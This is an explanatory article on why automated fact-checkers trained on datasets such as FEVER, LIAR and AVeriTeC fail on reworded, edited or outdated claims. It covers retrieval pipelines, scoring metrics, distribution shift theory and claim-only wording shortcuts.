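# Why Automated Fact-Checkers Fail on Reworded and Evolved Claims

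## How automated fact-checkers are built and trained

Automated fact-checkers are computer programs that judge whether a statement is true, or at least whether the available evidence supports it. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, do this work by hand, and one check can take several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021). In 2014 the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed dividing the work into steps that language-processing programs could handle one at a time: picking out statements worth checking, finding evidence, and reaching a verdict. Most later systems follow some version of that plan. They learn from fixed collections of labelled statements, and they often do worse on statements that someone has reworded, edited or applied to a new subject, or that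 later events have made out of date. Much of this weakness comes from how researchers build the systems and what they count as a correct answer.

A *claim* is the statement being checked, and *evidence* is the text that a system compares it with. A *retriever* searches for the evidence. A *verifier* takes the claim, usually with evidence, and outputs a *verdict*, most often "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. If an encyclopaedia entry is wrong, a verifier can compare a claim with it correctly and still label a false claim "supported".

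### From claim to verdict

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced the FEVER dataset in *FEVER* (2018), along with a simple system whose design became the template for the field. The dataset's only source of evidence is Wikipedia. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) uses a FEVER claim, "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England", as an example.

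The retriever first ranks Wikipedia pages by the words and word pairs they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and keeps the top five. It then ranks the sentences on those pages in much the same way and again keeps five. The Danes claim needs two sentences as evidence, one from Danes's page about her marriage to Hugh Dancy and one from Dancy's page giving his nationality. The claim does not mention Dancy, so a retriever that compares words is unlikely to fetch his page. About 12% of FEVER claims need evidence from more than one page. Finally, the verifier receives the claim together with the five sentences, joined into one string, and picks a verdict, which should be "supported" for the Danes claim.

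Errors in early steps carry through to the final verdict. In the original FEVER system, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the development claims that needed evidence. When the system narrowed those pages to five sentences, the figure fell to 44.22%. Thorne and colleagues reviewed 961 wrong answers by hand, counting a correct verdict with the wrong evidence as wrong. In 58% of them, the retriever had failed to find any correct evidence, while in only 14% the verifier reached the wrong verdict despite having suitable evidence.

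Systems meant for newsrooms add further stages. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper from a long-running fact-checking contest, describes this sequence: detecting claims worth checking, looking for an existing fact-check of each one, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing a short explanation. A single large language model can also run most of the sequence. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model under test breaks a complex claim into parts, gathers evidence for them and writes the justification and the verdict.

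### Fitting the verifier to labelled examples

A verifier usually learns through supervised training, which means adjusting a model until its outputs match answers that people have supplied. Each training example consists of a claim, a piece of evidence and the correct verdict. Pan, Zhang and Kan describe a typical set-up in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (2023). They took RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and fed it the claim and the evidence as one text with a separator between them.

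The model uses that text to compute a score for each possible verdict, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct verdict. A probability of 0.7 gives a penalty of about 0.36, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. After each small batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the penalty. Over many thousands of examples, the model comes to rely on whatever features of the input predict the labels. These may be features a careful reader would use, or shortcuts such as telltale wording in FEVER's refuted claims.

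The choice of training examples can matter as much as the model. FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some. They tried random sentences from all of Wikipedia and sentences from the page that the retriever ranked closest to the claim. When the verifier was given the correct evidence, training on random sentences produced higher accuracy (88.00% against 80.82%). When the full system was also required to find the right evidence, training on sentences from the closest page did better (32.57% against 23.53%). Training on random sentences had taught the model to recognise evidence that was plainly off the subject. A real retriever returns sentences that are on the subject but neither support nor refute the claim, and the model misclassified these as support or refutation.

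Many recent developers build fact-checkers without training a model themselves. In a 2025 contest on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from real fact-checks, only two of the seven competing teams trained a model for any part of their system, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025). Most gave a large language model instructions, often with a few solved examples. The winning team chose the examples from the AVeriTeC training set that were worded most like the claim being checked, so the labelled data still influenced the verdict.

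Researchers test a trained verifier on labelled claims held back from training. They usually choose these with a random split, which sets aside a fixed fraction of the collection at random, so the training and test sets have roughly the same mix of subjects, dates, verdicts and writing habits. A high test score is therefore good evidence that the verifier would do about as well on more claims from the same source, produced in the same way, but weak evidence of how it would do on claims from anywhere else.

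*Splytters* (2026), a paper on software for dividing datasets, illustrates this with a toy problem in which a program sorts points into two crescent shapes. The same kind of program reached 98% accuracy on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to make the test points unlike the training points. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found across a range of language tasks that random splits consistently overestimate how well a model will do on new data, and recommends more diverse data or deliberately difficult splits. A later review, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), argues instead that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. This view seems right for fact-checking. A random split is a reasonable way to test whether the verifier has learned from the collection, but the result is misleading when read as a forecast of how well it will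 handle next month's rumours.

### Three datasets

Pan and colleagues distinguish *artificial* claims, which paid annotators write for a dataset, from *natural* claims, which researchers collect from websites, forums and other places where people made them. FEVER consists of artificial claims. LIAR (Wang, *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, 2017) and AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) consist of natural ones.

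| | FEVER | LIAR | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445 | 12,836 | 4,568 |
| Origin | Annotators, working from Wikipedia | PolitiFact | 50 fact-checking organisations |
| Period | Wikipedia as of June 2017 | Mostly 2007–2016 | Up to December 2021 |
| Verdicts | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Evidence for the verifier | Wikipedia sentences | None | Questions and answers from the web |

FEVER's annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims about a single fact from each sentence, and then altered those claims in six ways. The guidelines use "Barack Obama toured the UK" as an example. An annotator could rephrase it ("President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom"), negate it, make it more specific, make it more general, swap in something similar ("Barack Obama visited France"), or swap in something of a different kind, such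 as attending a dinner. Some of these changes preserve the meaning and others reverse it. Annotators found it hard to vary their negations, and most just added "not" until the team redesigned the interface to discourage it.

In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from, and for the first two verdicts they marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified their choice. Sentences selected by human annotators as justification are called *gold evidence*. Five annotators independently labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Choosing between "refuted" and "not enough information" takes some judgement. The team advised that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships. Yet annotators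 labelled "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" as "refuted", based on a sentence that places the character in American comic books.

LIAR has no such annotation round because Wang downloaded ratings that PolitiFact's editors had already given to short statements from debates, interviews, advertisements and social media. The scale runs from "pants on fire" through "false", "barely true", "half true" and "mostly true" to "true". One entry is Donald Trump's claim, in the speech announcing his run for president, that American gross domestic product had fallen below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact found that growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years and rated the statement "pants on fire".

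Each statement comes with the speaker's name, job, party and home state, along with a tally of that speaker's past ratings. Wang's experiments give the verifier only this information and the statement's text. They retrieve no evidence and leave out PolitiFact's reasoning about the 42 occasions. The best model chose the right rating out of six for 27.4% of the test statements, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating. A system trained this way can learn how false political statements tend to sound and who tends to make them, but it cannot look anything up.

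The AVeriTeC dataset was an attempt to combine real-world claims with usable evidence. Annotators at a commercial firm extracted the main claim from each published fact-check, adding context where the claim was unclear on its own ("we have 21 million unemployed" needs a country and a date). A second annotator wrote questions to help check the claim, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, and chose a verdict independently. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the question-and-answer step and the independent verdict. If the verdicts differed again, the team discarded the claim.

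One claim, made by the American congressman Morgan Griffith in November 2020, is that "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." According to the answers, total emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Schlichtkrull and colleagues added this fourth label for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out something important.

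The evidence also had to predate the claim. Earlier datasets sometimes paired a claim with an article published later, which no fact-checker could have read at the time. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say they can guarantee this order only approximately, because Google's publication dates are sometimes wrong. Where a claim had no known date, the annotators also used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had covered the same claim first.

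FEVER splits its claims by source page and AVeriTeC by date, rather than purely at random. In FEVER, a test claim never comes from the same Wikipedia page as a training claim, but the annotators' guidelines, the encyclopaedia and the kind of claim are the same throughout. AVeriTeC's training claims end in August 2020 and its original test claims run to December 2021. For the first AVeriTeC contest, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) added 1,215 test claims that reach August 2023. A verifier trained on the earlier claims is therefore tested on later news, but still on the sort of claim that fact-checkers choose to write about.

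### Scoring a system

*Accuracy* is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict. It works well when the verdicts are about equally common, as they are in FEVER's test set and, roughly, in LIAR. Verdicts on natural claims are seldom so balanced. Journalists tend to pick statements they suspect are false, and 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's original test set are refuted.

*Macro-F1* gives the rarer verdicts more weight. For each verdict, precision is the share of claims given that verdict that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving it that received it. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of claims correctly given the verdict, divided by the number given it plus the number deserving it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all verdicts. Suppose a test set has 100 claims, of which 70 are refuted, 20 are supported and 10 lack enough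 information. One verifier answers "refuted" every time, while another tries to tell the three verdicts apart.

| | Always "refuted" | Attempts all three |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims correct (of 70) | 70 | 45 |
| Supported claims correct (of 20) | 0 | 14 |
| Not-enough-information claims correct (of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Uses of each verdict, in the same order | 100, 0, 0 | 52, 30, 18 |
| F1 for each verdict, in the same order | 0.82, 0, 0 | 0.74, 0.56, 0.43 |
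| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

A verifier that ignores its input can score high on accuracy but low on macro-F1. In the test set for the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, 71.9% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would reach 71.9% accuracy with a macro-F1 of about 0.21. However, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro-F1 does not treat all classes strictly equally, because precision depends on how common a class is in the test set. So macro-F1 scores from datasets with different mixtures of verdicts are not directly comparable.

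Accuracy and macro-F1 measure only whether the verdict is right. The *FEVER score* counts a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the system has also returned at least one complete set of gold evidence. For "not enough information" claims, only the verdict has to be right. The original system's test result fell from 50.91% to 31.87% under this rule. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports a much smaller drop for the winner of the first FEVER contest, from 68.21% accuracy to a FEVER score of 64.21%. The rule is sometimes too strict because annotators miss evidence. In 22% of the 961 errors examined by hand, the original system had found evidence that the annotators had not marked.

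Exact matching is possible only because everyone is searching the same copy of Wikipedia. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words, so the *AVeriTeC score* uses an approximate match. A system gets credit for a claim if its verdict is right and its retrieved evidence is similar enough to the gold evidence. At first, the evidence had to score at least 0.25 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap, after each gold question and answer was paired with its best counterpart. This crude test would have rejected a lot of sound human evidence. When two sets of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers matched each other at only 0.22 on average. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, for example, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa and another looked up its consumption per person. Both approaches are reasonable, but the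 resulting questions and answers share few words.

Since 2025 the AVeriTeC contest has scored evidence with a method that Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos describe in full in *Ev2R* (2026). A language model breaks the gold evidence into separate facts and checks how many of them the retrieved evidence supports. If the retrieved evidence supports half of them or fewer, the claim scores zero even if the verdict is correct. In a small human evaluation, Akhtar and colleagues found that the new evidence score had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's ratings of how much of the gold evidence a system had covered, compared with close to zero for the METEOR version. The winning AVeriTeC score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but the scoring method, test claims and hardware limits all changed between those years, so the drop does not mean that fact-checkers got worse.

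## Five ways a claim can differ from the training data

The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when Simona Halep beat Serena Williams in the final. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, and note that a system reading Halep's Wikipedia page should change its answer once the page includes the win.

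The claims a verifier checks can differ from its training data in five ways. They may concern new events, reword earlier claims, edit earlier claims so that the meaning changes, or cover subjects absent from the training data. The proportion of false claims may also change. A correct system should respond differently to each of these changes, so a single score on "new claims" is hard to interpret.

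Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, write the verdict as a function of the claim and its evidence, then add the timing of both as a further input. A simplified version is

v = f(c, e, t)

where v is the correct verdict, c the claim, e the evidence and t the time for which the verdict should hold. A trained verifier approximates f. The table starts from the Halep claim in June 2019, when the correct verdict was "supported", and makes one change at a time.

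| Change | Example | What differs | What a correct system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Simona Halep has never won a title at Wimbledon" | c, but not its meaning | Keeps the verdict |
| Meaning-changing edit | "Halep failed to ever win a French Open title" | c and its meaning | Reconsiders, and answers "refuted" (Halep won in 2018) |
| New subject or source | The original claim, when the verifier has learned only from American political statements | The kind of c and e | Applies the same standard as to familiar claims |
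| Changed fact | The original claim in August 2019 | t, and e once someone updates it | Switches to "refuted" |
| Changed share of true and false claims | The original claim, in a collection where most claims are false | Nothing about this claim | Keeps the verdict if the evidence is decisive, and is warier of "supported" if it is weak |

An edit that changes a claim's meaning does not always change the verdict. For example, replacing "Wimbledon" with "Australian Open" leaves the verdict at "supported", because Halep reached the Australian Open final in 2018 and lost. A system will therefore make mistakes if it always reverses its verdict after such an edit, or if it never does.

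Time also matters more for some claims than for others. "Smoking increases the risk of cancer", an example from *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (2020), is true whenever someone checks it. *DEFAME* (2024), a paper on checking claims that may include images, lists benchmark claims whose truth can change, such as "Oreos have a new Lady Gaga-themed cookie". It suggests adding dates to such claims, removing them, or confirming before each test that their labels are still correct. However, removing them also removes a way to test whether a system notices when facts change.

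Allein and colleagues gave their models the number of days between the publication of each claim and each evidence document, along with the timing of events mentioned in the text. They used MultiFC, a collection of 34,924 claims from fact-checking websites. Models with this information scored up to 15% higher in macro-F1 than versions without it, reaching 47.43%. Dates evidently help to predict the verdicts, though the task did not require the models to identify explicitly which facts were current.

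### Covariate, concept and label shift

A *distribution shift* is a statistical difference between a system's training data and the data it processes in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues reviewed the subject in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) and found that researchers were using several names for the same idea and sometimes applying one name to different ideas. They proposed common definitions based on the input, x, and the label, y. For a verifier, x is the text it reads and y is the correct verdict. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y) describes how common each verdict is. P(y|x) is the probability of a verdict given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input among claims with the same verdict.

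In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, so the system meets unfamiliar inputs that should be labeled by the same criteria as before. In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, false claims might become more common without reading any differently. In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the correct label for the same input changes. Where the input determines the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues also require P(x) to stay fixed under concept shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) omits this condition. The looser definition suits fact-checking better, because events that change the facts also change what people make claims about.

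The five differences correspond only roughly to standard types of distribution shift. Rewordings, meaning-changing edits and new subjects are closest to covariate shift. A changed fact is closest to concept shift, and a changed share of false claims is closest to label shift.

Whether a changed fact produces concept shift depends on what the verifier reads. A claim-only classifier, which predicts the verdict from the claim's text without evidence, faces concept shift because it receives the same words about Halep in June and in August, yet the correct verdict has changed. If a verifier also reads an up-to-date Wikipedia page, the change is a covariate shift, since the input is new in August but the rule for comparing a claim with a page is the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that a covariate shift may stop being one when the inputs lose information, as they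 do when the evidence is left out. The difference matters because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. Good retrieval therefore makes changed facts possible to handle, though still difficult.

Meaning-changing edits raise a similar issue. In FEVER, most claims containing "failed to" are labeled "refuted". A verifier that uses this shortcut will label the Halep claim "refuted" at any date, which is wrong in June 2019 and right in August only by luck. If someone edits claims so that "failed to" is equally common in true and false ones, the phrase no longer predicts the verdict. A verifier that depends on it then faces a concept shift, even though the rule for comparing claims with evidence stays the same.

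Covariate shift is too weak a description of rewording because it concerns whole populations of claims, whereas each claim and its rewording must receive the same verdict. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of a set of claims and on 80% of their rewordings. If it never gets both claims in a pair wrong, its verdicts differ on 40% of the pairs, even though its accuracy is the same on both sets.

A new source can bring new labelling rules as well as new subjects. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) reduces LIAR's six ratings to two by splitting the scale in the middle, so "half true" becomes "true" and "barely true" becomes "false". Other researchers convert the ratings differently, so the same statement can have opposite labels in two versions of one dataset, which is concept shift even though nothing in the world has changed.

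Several changes usually occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) both change, describing them as rarer than the others and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Such cases look ordinary in fact-checking, since next year's claims will concern new people and rest on new facts. Researchers do not always check which changes their tests contain. The 2022 review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* found that a growing proportion of studies set out to test generalisation without considering how the test data related to the training data. The review suggests that the main cause is the use of very large training collections, many of them closed to outsiders.

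### When most claims are false

Suppose a verifier labels every claim either "true" or "false" and is right on 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Given 500 true and 500 false claims, it labels 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones "true", so 400 of its 500 "true" verdicts, or 80%, are correct. Now suppose 850 of the 1,000 claims are false. The verifier labels 120 of the 150 true claims and 170 of the false ones "true", so only 120 of its 290 "true" verdicts, or about 41%, are correct.

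Accuracy is 80% in both cases and gives no warning. "False" verdicts even become more reliable, with 96% correct instead of 80%. In general, if π is the share of claims that are true, s the success rate on true claims and r the success rate on false claims, then

share of "true" verdicts that are correct = sπ / (sπ + (1 − r)(1 − π))

The calculation assumes that the two success rates, s and r, stay fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that they do under label shift. A claim's truth affects the verifier's output only through the claim's text, so if true claims read as they did before, and false claims do too, both rates stay the same. Lipton and colleagues compare label shift to an outbreak of pneumonia, which makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms.

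The same result lets users estimate the new share of true claims, π, without labelling any of them. In the example, the verifier answers "true" 29% of the time, so 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.29, which gives π = 0.15. Users can then adjust the verifier's confidence. Suppose its probabilities were accurate on balanced data and it rates a claim 70% likely to be true. Multiplying those odds of 7 to 3 by the new odds of 15 to 85 lowers the probability to about 29%. "True" remains the more likely answer only if the verifier's original probability was above 85%.

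The base rate of each label affects the right verdict only to the extent that the evidence leaves room for doubt. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that when the input determines the label, P(y|x) stays fixed even if the share of each label changes.

The estimate fails if false claims also become harder to recognise. If the verifier caught only 60% of them, it would label 46% of all claims "true", and the equation would put the share of true claims at 43% when it was still 15%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. If a newsroom's verifier starts answering "false" more often, the cause may be more falsehoods, or true claims on a subject that the verifier handles badly. Someone has to check a sample by hand to find out which.

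Fact-checkers' archives are a poor guide to how often claims are true in ordinary use because, according to *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, they may leave out many of a speaker's uncontroversial true statements.

### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier with two labels can do after a shift. They call the training setting the source and the new setting the target. For any classifier h in a given family,

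target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Error is the share of inputs that h labels wrongly. Two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and the divergence term, ½d, is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 10%, the divergence term is 15 percentage points and λ is 5 points, the target error is at most 30%.

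The real error may be far lower than this upper bound, and if the three terms add up to more than 100%, the bound rules nothing out. It also applies only to the average error over many claims, not to any particular claim.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a program to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the program does, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ is harder because it usually requires at least some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), and a newsroom lacks those labels when a new rumour appears.

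When facts change, λ can increase even if the divergence stays at zero. For example, a claim-only classifier might receive the same set of claims in June and August, while events in between reverse the correct verdict on 5% of them. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero and monitoring the incoming claims would reveal no shift. But any claim-only classifier must be wrong about each reversed claim in one month or the other, so λ is at least 5%.

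Making old and new inputs look more alike can do harm. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the source points lie between −1 and 0 on a line and the target points between 1 and 2. One rule labels all of them correctly, so λ is zero. They then shift both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1. The divergence falls to zero, but points that now coincide need opposite labels. Any classifier's error rates on the two sets now add to 100%, so a lower source error means a higher target error. Deleting dates from claims would create the same problem in the Halep example, because the June and August versions would become identical inputs with opposite verdicts.

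An experiment in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* suggests that a low measured divergence is weak evidence that a system will work well on new data. A simple program could tell sentences in a standard news collection from newly sampled news sentences with 69% accuracy, not much above the 64% it reached on two parts of the original collection. Yet a system for labelling parts of speech had almost twice the error on the new sentences as on a random split (7.3% of a random baseline's error, up from 3.8%). The program looked only at common words, so the result does not contradict the bound, but a newsroom relying on a similar check would have expected little extra error.

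Wholly new claims also create a problem for some later versions of the theory, including one by Zhao and colleagues, which replace λ with a direct measure of how far the source and target labelling rules disagree. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure is ill-defined when the target contains inputs outside the range of the source, because the source data don't determine how the source rule would label those inputs. Their alternative mostly compares each target input with source inputs close to it, and they tested it on enzyme and image data. For claims, the result would depend heavily on how closeness is measured, because a claim such as "Halep won a Wimbledon title" has nearly the same wording as its denial.

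### Borderline cases

A change that one part of a fact-checking system should ignore may be crucial to another. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) studies claim matching, which means finding an existing fact-check that applies to a new claim. It includes negation among the edits that users make, alongside typos and changes of dialect, and requires that the original fact-check still apply to the edited claim. For example, a fact-check of "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" also settles "Halep won a Wimbledon title". The retriever should return the same article for both claims, but the verifier should give them opposite verdicts because the negation changes the meaning.

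Adding "not" does not always reverse the verdict. Magomere and colleagues turn "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" into "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". The new sentence would ordinarily mean that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu, so if Covid-19 is deadlier, both sentences are false.

They also count changing "According to a Harvard study" to "According to an Oxford study" as an edit that retains the original meaning. This is reasonable if the claim is about the study's finding, such as that a certain food prevents cancer, and the university is named only to lend authority. The same fact-check then applies to both versions. But if the question is whether Harvard published such a study, the new version is a different claim, and it may be false even if the original is true. It is safest to split the sentence into two claims, one that the study exists and another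 that its finding is correct, because the edit changes only the first.

A claim's meaning can change even when its wording does not. "Halep failed to win Wimbledon last year" was true in June 2019, when "last year" meant 2018, but false in June 2020, when it meant 2019. A system has to convert "last year" into a date before it can tell whether two such claims are the same. Allein and colleagues do this with software that finds expressions of time and interprets them relative to the publication date. When they checked it by hand on ten claims and the accompanying documents, the software had failed to find about 44% of these expressions.

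## Predicting verdicts from the wording of the claim alone

A program can choose the right verdict for most FEVER claims without evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the text of the claims alone, and it classified 61.7% of the development claims correctly. Giving every claim the same verdict would have scored 33.3%, because the three possible verdicts are equally common in the development set. NSMN, the leading system in the first FEVER contest, used evidence as well as the claims and scored 69.7%, only eight points more than BERT.

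Many researchers explain the failures of verifiers on new claims with an argument that starts from results like this one:

1. In the training set, certain wordings go with certain verdicts.
2. Training rewards a verifier for using that correlation.
3. The correlation is weaker, absent or reversed in other claims.
4. A verifier that relies on it therefore makes more mistakes on those claims.

The claim-only result shows that a claim's wording correlates with its verdict, but not that ordinary verifiers use this correlation, because this version of BERT received only the claim. A verifier that also receives evidence might not rely on the wording.

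A verifier can lower its training penalty by using the wording of a claim. In FEVER's training set, 55% of claims are supported, 20% are refuted and 25% lack enough information. Among claims containing the phrase "did not", the shares are 11%, 83% and 6%, according to slides by Schuster and colleagues. A verifier that has learned only the overall shares has an average penalty of about 1.47 on these claims. Learning the shares for the phrase cuts the penalty to about 0.57 without using any evidence. A verifier that correctly compared every claim with its evidence would have a penalty close to zero and gain nothing from the phrase, but that comparison is much harder to learn than spotting the phrase.

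### Finding the telltale phrases

Percentages alone are a poor way to find such phrases, since a phrase that occurs once always has a 100% association with some verdict. Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by *local mutual information* (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

Here w is a phrase and l a verdict. The first factor, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this verdict. The logarithm compares how often the verdict goes with the phrase, p(l|w), with how common the verdict is overall, p(l). Suppose a dataset contains a million two-word phrases, 200,000 of them in refuted claims. These counts are invented:

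| Phrase | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 2,000 | 1,660 | 83% | 2,362 |
| "never yodelled" | 4 | 4 | 100% | 6 |
| "in the" | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 0 |

For "did not", the calculation is 0.00166 × ln(0.83 / 0.20), or about 0.00236. "Never yodelled" is more strongly associated with the verdict but is too rare to help a verifier much, and "in the" is common but doesn't help predict the verdict.

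In the real training set, "did not" ranks first among phrases associated with refuted claims, followed by "yet to" (90% of claims containing it are refuted), "does not" (78%), "refused to" (87%) and "failed to" (88%). Schuster and colleagues attribute these phrases to how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. Other phrases, such as "at least" (72% supported), are associated with supported claims, though this pattern is less stable.

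The negative phrases are just as predictive in the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. But some of the top phrases for "not enough information" are names, such as "Wyatt Earp" and "Tim Rice", that never occur in the development set. Splitting FEVER by Wikipedia page therefore makes memorised names less useful, but a verifier that relies on the annotators' habits will still do well on FEVER's own test.

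A claim-only classifier might also succeed because it has stored real facts. BERT learned from Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER, so it could have stored facts that contradict some of the false claims. To estimate how much this matters, Schuster and colleagues trained two copies of an older model, InferSent. One started with GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that summarise how words are used in a large body of text, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random numbers and scored 54.1%. This second copy had no knowledge from outside FEVER and still beat the baseline by 21 points, so stored facts can't be the main explanation for InferSent's score. They might explain more of BERT's score, since BERT holds far more information than GloVe.

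The objection is stronger for recent large language models. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without giving it any evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and reached a verdict on the rest from what it had stored in training. A high claim-only score from such a model therefore doesn't show whether the model used memory, wording or both.

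### A test set with balanced wording

Schuster and colleagues built a *symmetric test set* to find out whether verifiers that read evidence still depend on the wording of the claim. They started with 239 pairs of claim and evidence from FEVER. For each pair they wrote a second pair with the same verdict but a contrary fact, and then crossed the two. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor:

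| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | Supported (original pair) | Refuted |
| Claim: Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a classifier that reads only the claim scores exactly 50% on the full set of 956 pairs. So does a classifier that reads only the evidence. Prior knowledge that Roth really is English doesn't help either, because the correct verdict depends on the evidence supplied. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases.

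Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers, including ESIM, an older neural network for comparing sentences. All three did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims.

| Verifier | FEVER development claims | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

The baseline for the 58% score is 33%, not 50%, because these scores leave out the original pairs. In the Roth example, the remaining pairs are the English claim with American evidence and the American claim with each kind of evidence. A classifier that ignores evidence, and that labelled the original pair correctly, would get the English claim wrong here and exactly one of the other two pairs right. The three verifiers were therefore using the evidence to some extent, but it often failed to change their verdict. Adding back the 239 original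 pairs raises NSMN's score to about 69%.

A much smaller model comes closer to ignoring the evidence. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained TinyBERT on FEVER claims together with their evidence. TinyBERT has about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It reached 69.4% on the development set but only 43.1% on the symmetric set. This fits their broader argument that models with little capacity learn a dataset's shortcuts first.

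The choice of original pairs probably made the drops in accuracy larger. Schuster and colleagues wanted to measure the drop on the new pairs, so they drew all 239 original pairs from cases that NSMN had labelled correctly. This selection favours claims where a shortcut happened to give the right answer, and the same shortcut gives the wrong answer once the pairs are crossed. ESIM and BERT were not used in the selection, and their accuracy fell about as far as NSMN's. But they had learned from the same training data, so the selection may have made their drops larger too.

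There is also some doubt about what the symmetric set measures. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examined 316 claims from the set and found explicit negation words in only 22. Most of the edits replace a noun or a date, such as "founded in 1971" with "founded in 1991", so relying on "did not" can directly cause few mistakes on these claims. Some of the drop in performance may instead come from difficulty noticing one changed detail between two nearly identical sentences. That problem needs a different remedy, and the symmetric set can't distinguish it from reliance on wording.

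### Wording and evidence in real claims

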